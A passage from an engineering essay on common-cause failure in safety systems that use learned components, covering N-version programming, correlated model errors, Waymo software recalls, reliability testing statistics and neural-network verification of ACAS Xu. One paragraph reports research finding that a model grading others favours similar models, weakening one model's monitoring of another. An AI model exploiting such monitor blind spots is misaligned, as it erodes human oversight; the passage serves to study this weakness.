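3. Try to rule the defect out. The applicant can build diversity into the system, test it so thoroughly that no defect could remain, or justify another defence. An example is a separate timer that puts the equipment in its safe state if the computer stalls.
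4. Assume that any remaining defect strikes during each accident in the safety analysis, taking one accident at a time. All four computers might stay silent. They might also start only part of the emergency equipment while reporting success, which could confuse operators for longer than complete silence would.
5. Find something else that copes. It can be an existing backup trip, a new diverse system, or an operator who has enough time to act. It does not have to be safety-grade, but it must be good enough for the job and unlikely to contain the same defect.
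6. Compare the consequences with the limits. In an accident, the radiation released must stay within the dose guideline, and the coolant boundary and containment must remain intact. For more frequent disturbances, the dose limit is a tenth of the guideline.
7. Consider false actions separately. The analyst treats a false action by all four computers as the start of an event and checks that the plant can handle it.

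An applicant who takes the risk-informed route uses the plant's risk model to work out how much the shared defect matters, then chooses defences to match. On either route, the staff also look for the independent displays and manual controls.

Step 3 is the difficult one for a learned component. To rule out a defect by testing, the applicant must cover every combination and sequence of inputs over their full range, which is infeasible for a network with forty sensor readings. To rule it out by internal diversity, the applicant must show that each diverse part can perform the function alone, and that the parts share no resources or engineering tools whose failure could affect them all. Two networks trained with the same software on the same data would have trouble meeting the second condition. In the international framework that Garcia describes, software includes its supporting data, and analysts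 must consider engineering tools as possible common causes.

Step 5 is more promising. The applicant can accept that a defect might make the network in every channel fail to respond, and show that a different system would still protect the plant. The remaining issue is how different that system has to be.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any given pair fails together on one input in a million.

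In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar reflections and determined whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran each program on a million more tests.

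The researchers compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of 241 results, including intermediate ones, differed.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On some tests, eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, the chance of that happening even once in the experiment would have been less than one in a billion.

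Diversity still helped. From the published counts, one can calculate how often a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs would have failed. A single program failed about 700 times in a million tests on average, and the group of three would have failed about 37 times. That is 19 times better, whereas independent failures would have made it several hundred times better. The 19-fold improvement is, by coincidence, close to the limit of 20 set by the beta factor of 0.05 in the four-channel example.

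Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would find the same parts of a problem difficult. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts caused them the most trouble.

In a passage quoted by the embedded-systems writer Ganssle, Knight and Leveson reject the independence model at the 99% confidence level, but only for the problem they had set. Supporters of N-version programming had reason to object to any broader conclusion. More than half of the programmers were undergraduates, most had only a few months of work experience, and the researchers did not impose a development method. Supporters argued that a disciplined process would leave fewer faults. Another weakness is that the experiment counted two programs as failing together even if they got different parts of the 241 results wrong, a difference that a voter might have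 noticed.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these supporters of making inaccurate statements about the work.

The objections about discipline are fair, but they don't justify assuming independence. A better process reduces the number of faults, but to make failures independent it would also have to be especially good at removing shared faults. These may be the hardest to find because they come from the difficult parts of the problem. After further study of the causes of the shared failures, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably not reduce them much.

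Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers cannot determine by experiment whether very reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 demands and their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10 billion demands, and a team would need tens of billions of realistic tests to confirm that rate.

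Knight and Leveson also describe systems that use two programs without relying on a vote. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. In a Swedish railway system, disagreement turned the signals red. These systems don't have to determine which program is right, because they can go to a safe state or a backup. They fail to detect an error only when both programs make errors similar enough to pass the comparison.

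### Why hard inputs defeat several versions

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* that two teams can work independently and still produce programs that fail together, because some inputs are harder than others.

For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen competent team fails on x. θ is near 0 for easy inputs and higher for hard ones, such as cases the specification describes unclearly. A single program's probability of failure is E[θ], where E is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs.

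Now take two teams that never communicate. On one particular input, their failures are independent, so the probability that both programs fail is θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much harder some inputs are than others. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In this model, two programs therefore fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and almost always more often.

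Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a hard input with probability 0.1, independently of each other. Neither fails on the other 99%. Each program then has an overall failure probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or on one demand in 10,000. This is a hundred times the rate of 0.001², or one in a million, that would hold if their failures were independent across all inputs. The rate is higher because a failure of the first program shows that the input is hard, which raises the second program's chance of failing from 0.001 to 0.1.

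With the same numbers, suppose each channel of the four-channel protection system runs a program from a different team, and the system fails when three or more channels fail. It then fails on a hard input with probability 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.0037. Only 1% of inputs are hard, so its overall failure probability is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. Four independent channels with the same individual failure rate would fail on 4 demands in a billion. The system built by separate teams therefore fails about 9,000 times as often as one with independent channels, though only about 1/27 as often as a single channel.

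### When two methods can do better than independence

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, allow the teams to use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The result becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

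Suppose each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, each of which defeats it with probability 0.1. The result depends on how far the two groups overlap:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | How often both fail |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 |
| One in ten | 1 in 100,000 |
| One in a hundred | 1 in a million, as with independence |
| None | Never, in this model |

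Models A and B fail independently only if B is no more likely to fail on inputs that are hard for A than on other inputs. Halving the overlap between their failures only halves the rate of joint failure, so a second method that differs somewhat from the first gives a modest benefit.

Engineers can choose methods to reduce the overlap in their failures. For example, one program might calculate a reactor's power from the flow and temperature of the coolant while another uses neutron detectors. A sudden temperature change that causes an error in the first calculation need not affect the second. But the covariance between their failures is as hard to measure as any other very small probability, so in practice engineers have to argue that the two methods have different weaknesses.

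### Networks trained on the same material

Both formulas also apply to neural networks, with θ(x) as the probability that a network produced by a particular training process gives the wrong answer on x. Repeated training runs produce different networks because developers usually start from random weights and present the examples in random order.

Identical frozen copies are the extreme case because they always fail together on a bad input. For them, θ is always 0 or 1, so E[θ²] equals E[θ] and adding a second copy does not make failure less likely.

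Retraining the network from different random weights helps with some errors, such as those on inputs near the boundary between normal and abnormal, where two runs may disagree. Two runs are much less likely to disagree usefully about a situation that the training data never covered. The water-level network's training data contained no fast fall in pressure, so θ could be close to 1 in such an accident, and a second network trained on the same data would add little protection.

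Networks from separate organisations may share more than their developers realise. Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues (2021) examined this at Idaho National Laboratory in *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning*. (The cover is dated September 2021, but the report may be from 2023, judging by its number.) They compared two possible uses of image recognition in nuclear plants, reading gauges and watching for fires, with the rules for digital safety systems.

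Developers of such systems often train on public collections of images and video, and it isn't always possible to tell how much these collections overlap. Many developers also start from the same publicly available models, already trained to detect shapes and textures. Al Rashdan and colleagues conclude that the independence of the resulting networks is questionable, which leaves them open to common-cause failure.

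In one of their examples, firefighters often appear in the training pictures of fires, so a network may learn to report a firefighter as a fire. A second company that trains a different network on the same pictures could easily end up with the same fault. A test set that contains pictures from the training data can also hide the problem, because it makes a network look better than it is.

Al Rashdan and colleagues suggest using models with different architectures and data sets and comparing their outputs before an alarm sounds. They add that complete independence may be hard to demonstrate even then, and offer a thermal camera or a human observer as alternatives. They base their conclusion on how developers work and did not test it by training two networks and counting the shared errors.

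### Measured correlation between models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured shared errors among more than 350 language models, using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree about 33% of the time.

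Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed, which is more worrying for anyone hoping that diverse models will fail independently.

A system that compares two models' outputs and goes to a safe state if they disagree would therefore miss 60% of the cases in which both models fail.

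In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of similarity between models that adjusts for their accuracy. This adjustment is needed because accurate models often agree by chance. If two unrelated models are each right 95% of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of questions. With this adjustment, and taking into account the models' confidence in each answer, they found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. They also found that a model used to grade others favoured those similar to it, which matters if developers want one model to monitor another.

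These numbers may not carry over directly to a reactor or a vehicle. Most of the tests were exam-style questions, whose wrong answers are often written to be tempting. Some answer keys may be wrong, and two models that both gave the correct answer would then appear to share an error. Language models also learn from much of the same public text, whereas a flow estimator might learn from one plant's private records. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that two models fail independently just because they have different makers.

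Language models have also revived interest in N-version programming because they can write many versions of a program cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes. The versions are ordinary code that engineers can read and test. But if one model writes all of them, it may misread an unclear sentence in the specification the same way each time. Using several models should help, but probably less than using several unrelated teams would, given Kim and colleagues' findings.

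Developers can measure how often their own models fail together. Suppose two water-level networks are each wrong in 100 of 100,000 simulated accidents. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared errors would be 0.1, so there would usually be none. If the developers find 30, both networks fail in 3 of every 10,000 simulated accidents, and adding the second network has reduced the failure rate only by a factor of about three.

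This comparison can reveal dependence between the networks but can't establish that they fail independently. If the simulator calculates the wrong water level in some accidents, both networks will learn the wrong level, and the test will count their answers as correct because its labels contain the same error.

### Diversity of algorithm, data, sensors and physical principle

Designers can make two components different in several ways, and each deals with a different kind of defect:

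| What differs | Example | Defects that it can keep apart | What the pair may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A neural network and a decision tree trained on the same records | Programming errors and the quirks of one type of model | Gaps and wrong labels in the records; sensors |
| Training data | Networks trained on records from different simulators | Gaps and wrong labels in one set of records | Sensors; accidents that neither simulator models well |
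| Sensors | A visible-light camera and an infrared camera | Glare, darkness or a fault in one type of camera | Training methods; smoke or damage that affects both |
| Physical principle | A trip on falling coolant pressure and one on rising pressure in the containment building | Errors in interpreting either measurement | Accidents that change only one of the two; mistakes in the safety analysis |

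Changing only the algorithm is the easiest way to diversify models and usually the least effective. A decision tree and a neural network trained on the same examples will make different errors on inputs that fall between those examples, but if the examples include no rapid drop in pressure, neither model has any basis for handling one.

Different training data is better in principle, but simulators often use the same textbook equations and the same few experiments, so two of them can be wrong about the same accident. Developers would have to trace where the data came from, which may be impossible for public image collections.

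Feeding a visible-light camera and an infrared camera into one network protects the system against a broken camera, but a defect in the network can still cause the system to fail. Different sensors help against such a defect only if their signals stay separate.

The case for low covariance between failures is strongest when the systems rely on different physical principles. For example, when a coolant pipe breaks inside the containment building, pressure falls in the pipe and rises in the building. Something that makes a network misinterpret coolant pressure has no obvious effect on a switch that responds to building pressure. An engineer can make this argument without knowing how the network works.

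But the second trip is useful only in accidents that affect what it measures. If a steam generator tube breaks, coolant leaks into the steam system, and the building's pressure may change too little to trip the switch. The diversity assessment therefore considers each accident separately. A diverse trip might make a learned one acceptable for pipe breaks but provide no protection when a steam generator tube breaks.

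Combining several kinds of diversity is better than relying on one. A second neural network from another supplier may differ from the original learned component only in the first row of the table, while a conventional trip that has its own sensors, measures a different physical quantity and runs a few lines of readable code differs in every row.

### One model in a whole fleet

Common-mode failure can also affect separate machines. If all the taxis in a driverless fleet run the same software, the same situation can cause any of them to fail, and a bad release puts the whole fleet at risk at once. The taxis are not redundant channels, however, because one cannot take over when another makes a mistake.

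Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had such a failure in autumn 2025. Some of its vehicles stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo described the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

The cause was an interaction between an old feature and a new prediction method. Waymo's software had long moved a vehicle out of the way if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a vehicle waiting for a school bus as being in the way and move it off. Developers commonly train such predictors on data, but the filing does not identify this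 one as a learned model.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the first known incident occurred on 22 September, and media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and updated the vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The two counts need not match, because Waymo included only citations it had traced to this defect.

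Every vehicle had this software fault, which certain encounters with a school bus could trigger, whereas a mechanical fault would usually affect some of the vehicles at different times. But the shared software also let Waymo repair the entire fleet in less than two weeks once it had a fix.

Later recalls followed the same pattern. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross. That one incident led to a recall covering both the fifth and sixth generations of the company's driving system (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In June, another recall covered 3,871 units whose software could let vehicles enter closed construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, 2026).

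A shared trigger can also overload the people who are supposed to help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights over a large area, and some Waymo vehicles stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. According to Waymo, its vehicles could treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation, and the power cut led to so many requests at once that the answers came late.

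Here the software did not misread the road as it had with the school buses. The vehicles shared a cautious rule and a limited number of human helpers. This arrangement had been adequate while dark signals were rare and scattered. An analyst who considered one vehicle at a time would have found the design sensible, since a person was available to resolve any doubt. Although stopping may be safe for a single taxi, a street full of stopped taxis can delay a fire engine.

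Nuclear operators could create a similar dependence by installing the same learned component at many plants. They could limit it within each plant by installing a new version in two of the four channels and leaving the old one in the others. If the new version failed on a demand, both older channels would have to work, as with the learned filter in two channels. Operators would also have to show that the old version would not fail on the same input, and it might if developers made the new version by retraining the old one.

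## Can testing or proof qualify a learned component?

If a second model adds little protection, engineers need direct evidence that the first one works. They can run it on many demands and count the failures, or they can try to prove that it never fails within a defined set of inputs. Testing works even for a network nobody understands, but it only puts an upper bound on how often the network fails. A proof covers every input in the set, including ones nobody would think to test, but engineers first have to specify what the network must do.

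### How many demands a network has to pass

Suppose a network fails on each demand with probability p, and a failure on one demand doesn't change the chance of failure on the next. The network then passes n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below a target, testers need enough demands that a network exactly at the target would pass them all no more than one time in twenty:

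(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts as 299 for a target of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. If the network fails once, testers can still support the claim with a longer test:

| Target | Demands needed with no failures | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,700 |
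| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

A network must be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. For a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, it must complete 2,995 demands without a failure. A network that fails once in 2,000 demands passes only 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 passes 74% of the time.

The 95% confidence is also weaker if developers test several networks and keep one that passes. If they train twenty networks that each fail once in 1,000 demands and test them all, they should expect one to pass. Developers can easily train another network, so a test report needs to state how many they tried.

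Pressure in a reactor might fall to the trip point once in ten years, so 3,000 real demands would take 30,000 years of operation. Testers have to use simulated accidents instead. If each takes ten minutes, 30,000 of them take 5,000 hours, which is about seven months on one simulator or just over four days on fifty. It is therefore practical to test a protection system against a target of one failure in 10,000 demands.

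### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft designers aim for a harder target of less than one failure of the most serious kind per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, testers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one copy would take about 342,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand copies about 342 years.

The best-known statement of this problem is Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example uses a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average.

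They also considered testers who fix each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment they cite, a program's probability of failure per input dropped from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of the first fault and the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after testers removed 23 faults. But the last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. Extrapolation is even less convincing for a neural network, because retraining it to remove one fault can create others.

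Butler and Finelli found one exception. Testing takes much less time if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run each one quickly. For a system with one input a month and tests that take a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 16 days. They doubted this would help with the real-time systems they had in mind, whose inputs arrive several times a second. They also pointed out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A reactor trip system receives few demands, but each one is an accident that unfolds over minutes, so the exception helps only partly.

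Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian inference, which updates an earlier degree of belief when new evidence arrives. In a December 2025 mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini summarised their argument that the operation possible before certification adds almost nothing to people's initial confidence in a claim of one aircraft accident in a billion hours.

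A simple case shows why. Suppose an assessor begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees t hours without a failure. The probability of another s hours without a failure is

t / (t + s).

After 10,000 trouble-free hours of flight tests, the assessor can give a probability of one half to another 10,000 trouble-free hours, but only 1 in 100,000 to a billion.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety integrity level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

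### What the count assumes

The arithmetic is valid only if the test demands resemble real ones, the component doesn't change, and someone can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Proven-in-use claims depend on the same conditions.

Suppose the water-level network from earlier fails in every accident where pressure falls quickly, and these accidents make up 1 in 50 real demands. If the simulator never produces a fast pressure drop, the network can pass all 2,995 tests. The testers would claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 when the true figure is at least 1 in 50. More tests on the same simulator would increase their confidence in the wrong figure. Distribution shift can cause the same error later, even if the tests matched real demands at first.

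The demands must also be independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats each decision by an image classifier as one demand and assumes that the decisions come independently from a stable mix of situations. That is a strong assumption for a camera, because a classifier that recognises a pedestrian in one image will probably recognise her in the next. At 30 images a second, 3,000 consecutive images cover only 100 seconds of driving.

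If developers retrain the network, they have a new component and must restart the test count from zero. They also need new tests if they added the failed cases to the training data. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes Littlewood and Wright's stricter rule for repaired software, under which the assessor assumes that the repair changed nothing and counts both the failure and the earlier successes. This rule seems right for a retrained network, although even it is too optimistic if retraining has made the network worse.

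A component that keeps learning in service changes too quickly to test. Adelard points out that the developers would have to show that every possible change in the component's behaviour is safe, and considers this infeasible in most cases.

If the method for checking the network's answers misses errors, the network looks better than it is. If it misses half of all wrong answers, testers need about 6,000 apparent successes to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The worst method is to check answers against the simulator used to train the network, because the two have the same errors.

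### Combining tests with other evidence

Assessors usually start with some opinion of the software, based on how the developers worked, what reviewers found and how simple the design is. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 70% confident that this software has no faults". Many detailed sets of beliefs are consistent with such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer after the tests.

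Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from confidence that software has no faults. Let c be that confidence, and let q be the probability of failure on each demand if there is a fault. After r demands without failure, the probability that the next n also succeed is

[c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ⁿ] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ʳ].

Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses the value that makes the result smallest. A large q would probably have caused a failure already, and a tiny q hardly threatens the future, so the worst value lies in between. If the future period is as long as the past one, the formula gives:

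| Confidence in no faults before testing | Lowest probability that the next r demands succeed, after r successes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 70% | 91% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 0% | No useful lower limit |

This helps explain how airliners can enter service without a billion hours of testing. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby credits the reasoning to Strigini and Povyakalo. At first only a few aircraft fly, and the manufacturer needs confidence for perhaps six months, which the flight tests are long enough to support. Six months of safe service then support confidence for a longer period with more aircraft, and so on. If a problem appears, the authorities can ground the fleet until engineers fix it.

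For a learned component, the left-hand column of the table is the difficult one. If developers know that their network gives wrong answers on some inputs, c is zero, and the method adds little to ordinary testing. They could redefine a fault as an error large enough to prevent a trip, but they would then need a reason to believe that the network makes no such errors, and good average accuracy doesn't provide one. Frequent retraining also interrupts the process Rushby describes, because each new version needs its own record.

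Doubt about whether the tests are independent weakens the result further. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. If the assessor also doubts that the tests are independent, confidence can level off below 100% however many tests the system passes. For example, suppose the assessor sees a 10% chance that both the system is just worse than the target and the tests are so alike that passing one means passing them all. No number of passed tests can rule this out, so confidence that the system has no faults stays at or below 70/(70 + 10), or 87.5%.

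Assessors also have to find the most pessimistic starting belief separately for each measure of reliability. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that the most pessimistic belief for one measure can be optimistic for another.

### Doubt about the safety claim itself

Regulators accept claims of one failure in a billion hours for conventional aircraft systems based on thorough design and checking, but these claims are sometimes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, cite the 737 MAX as an example and argue that risk assessments should include the probability that the safety case is mistaken. In early operation, a reasonable upper bound on the risk is much higher than the approved figure and depends heavily on that probability. The bound falls as the system runs without accidents or other surprises.

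The same authors had put numbers on this a year earlier (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*). Suppose engineers claim a failure probability of one in a billion per demand and are 99% sure of it. If they are wrong, they are certain that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000. The upper limit for the next demand is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

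or 1 in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Improving the claim to one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference.

Safe operation reduces this limit slowly. In another of their examples, engineers are 80% confident that an accident happens on no more than 1 mission in 100,000. They need 1,000 accident-free missions before they can justify a limit of 1 in 10,000. An airliner can fly that many in about a year, but a reactor trip system that is needed once in ten years would take 10,000 years, or a century if a hundred plants shared their experience. Protection systems therefore depend more on evidence gathered before they enter service.

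Bishop and colleagues recommend fall-back arguments, which support a more modest claim if the main one fails. Suppose developers use simulations to claim that a learned trip fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, and are 80% confident that the simulations were realistic. If the simulations were unrealistic, the developers can claim only that the trip fails on at most 1 in 10 demands. Allowing for both possibilities, the overall failure probability is at most about 2 in 100 per demand. If separate evidence showed that the trip fails at most 1 time in 100 even in accidents the simulator handles badly, that limit would fall to about 2 in 1,000. Ten times as many runs on the same simulator would barely change the limit.

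This explains why regulators welcome evidence that would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, according to *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025).

### What a neural-network verifier proves

The most studied use of proof is on ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions by advising them to turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table. The table was too large for aircraft computers, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space.

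The early prototype contains 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. That network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The advice is one of five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no action.

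To use a verifier, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a property that the output must have everywhere in that region. For example, one ACAS Xu property requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

The verifier then searches for an input that breaks the rule. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it has two modes. Once every neuron's mode is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which a computer can check exactly. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

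Most of these combinations of modes never occur in a small region. For example, if a neuron calculates 2a − b + 2, and both a and b lie between 0 and 1, the result is always between 1 and 4, so the verifier can ignore the neuron's zero mode. The verifier calculates such limits layer by layer and splits the problem in two only when a neuron could be in either mode. The search ends with a proof, an input that violates the property, or a timeout.

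In 2017, Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks, which were much larger than earlier methods could handle. They proved the head-on property for all 42 networks they tried. For some other properties, the verifier found violations or ran out of time.

The head-on proof covered a narrow region. The intruder was between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost exactly ahead, and both aircraft were flying at more than 950 feet per second. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, and a turn at 3 degrees per second would hardly change their paths. The proof shows that the network gives sensible advice in that situation, but provides little evidence about whether the aircraft avoids a collision.

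### From one answer to a whole encounter

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions when they control an aircraft throughout an encounter. Their assumptions were generous: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every instruction immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

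They worked backwards from the collisions. They counted a near mid-air collision when the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these situations into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, the method was as follows:

1. Calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
2. Round those positions, speeds and headings to fixed steps, and run the networks to see which of the earlier situations would have produced the advice that led here.
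3. Discard the others and go back another second.
4. Stop when no earlier situation remains, or when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range.

If every group runs out of earlier situations, no encounter can end in a collision, at least in the version with rounded inputs. If the search gets back to the edge of the range, it has found an encounter that ends in a collision. Bak and Tran then replayed that encounter with the original networks, without rounding the inputs.

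They usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft from behind. The slow aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, but the network turns it back and causes the collision. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder is directly behind the aircraft, where the angle to it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the input is the cause.

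The earlier proofs did not rule out these encounters because each proof covered only one output from one network. An encounter can last more than two minutes, with new advice every second and frequent switches between networks, so a sequence of advice can be unsafe even if each piece looks reasonable. The proofs also did not account for how quickly the aircraft turns, and the unsafe encounters included many situations outside the regions the proofs covered.

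Random tests would probably have missed many of them too. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters. A batch averaged 17 unsafe encounters when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the altitude difference was shrinking, so most batches of the second kind contained none. A tester who saw none in a batch could correctly claim that fewer than about 2 per million random encounters are unsafe. But that rate is an average over random speeds and directions, and an aircraft that often meets the same kind of traffic could face a much higher risk.

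The results concern an early prototype, and Bak and Tran did prove that, under their assumptions, the version with rounded inputs is safe if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, however, they found a collision when using the original networks. Designers could use such a proof to limit the conditions in which the system may operate, but they would have to build the rounding into the aircraft's software, because the proof does not cover the original networks.

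### Larger networks and ordinary arithmetic

Verifiers have improved much since 2017. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where each tool must prove a property or find a violation within a time limit. ACAS Xu has been one of the standard problems. α,β-CROWN, which uses graphics processors to calculate limits on the neurons' values, won every year from 2021 to 2024. Some competition networks have been far larger than ACAS Xu, including an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

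The properties verified for large image networks are usually modest. Typically, an engineer chooses a photograph and checks whether the classification stays the same if every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. A proof of this shows that some kinds of sensor noise and deliberate manipulation cannot change the classification of that photograph. It does not show that the original classification was right, or cover the same scene from two metres to the left. Knowing the size of a verified network is therefore of little use without knowing which property was proved and for which inputs.

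Rounding can also void a verifier's guarantee, as Bak and Tran note. Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round after each step, and different processors may round differently. In 2020, Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to construct inputs that changed a network's answer even though a verifier had declared this impossible. The errors are tiny and matter mainly close to a decision boundary, so engineers can allow for them with a margin, but they have to calculate that margin for the processor they install.

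### Properties that nobody can write down

Proving that a network recognises every pedestrian would require a mathematical description of every image that contains one. The description would have to include people in raincoats, behind parked cars and pushing bicycles, and exclude statues and posters. Nobody knows how to write such a description. Engineers can use a graphics program to define a set of images, but the proof then covers only the pedestrians that the program can draw.

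The water-level network has a milder form of this problem. Its developers would like to prove that the estimate is never more than 10 centimetres above the true level. But the true level is not one of the twelve readings, so to state the property they need equations that describe which combinations of readings can occur at each level. These equations must include what happens when water boils in an instrument's pipe, or the proof will not cover that case.

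Some useful properties can be stated using only the network's inputs and outputs. Developers could try to prove that the estimate never exceeds the highest level reading by more than 20 centimetres, or that it never rises when all the level readings fall and the other inputs stay the same. These properties rule out some erratic behaviour, but an estimate can satisfy both and still be too high if every instrument reads too high. Engineers can also enforce such limits with a simple monitor and verify the monitor instead of the network.

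### Small networks with few inputs

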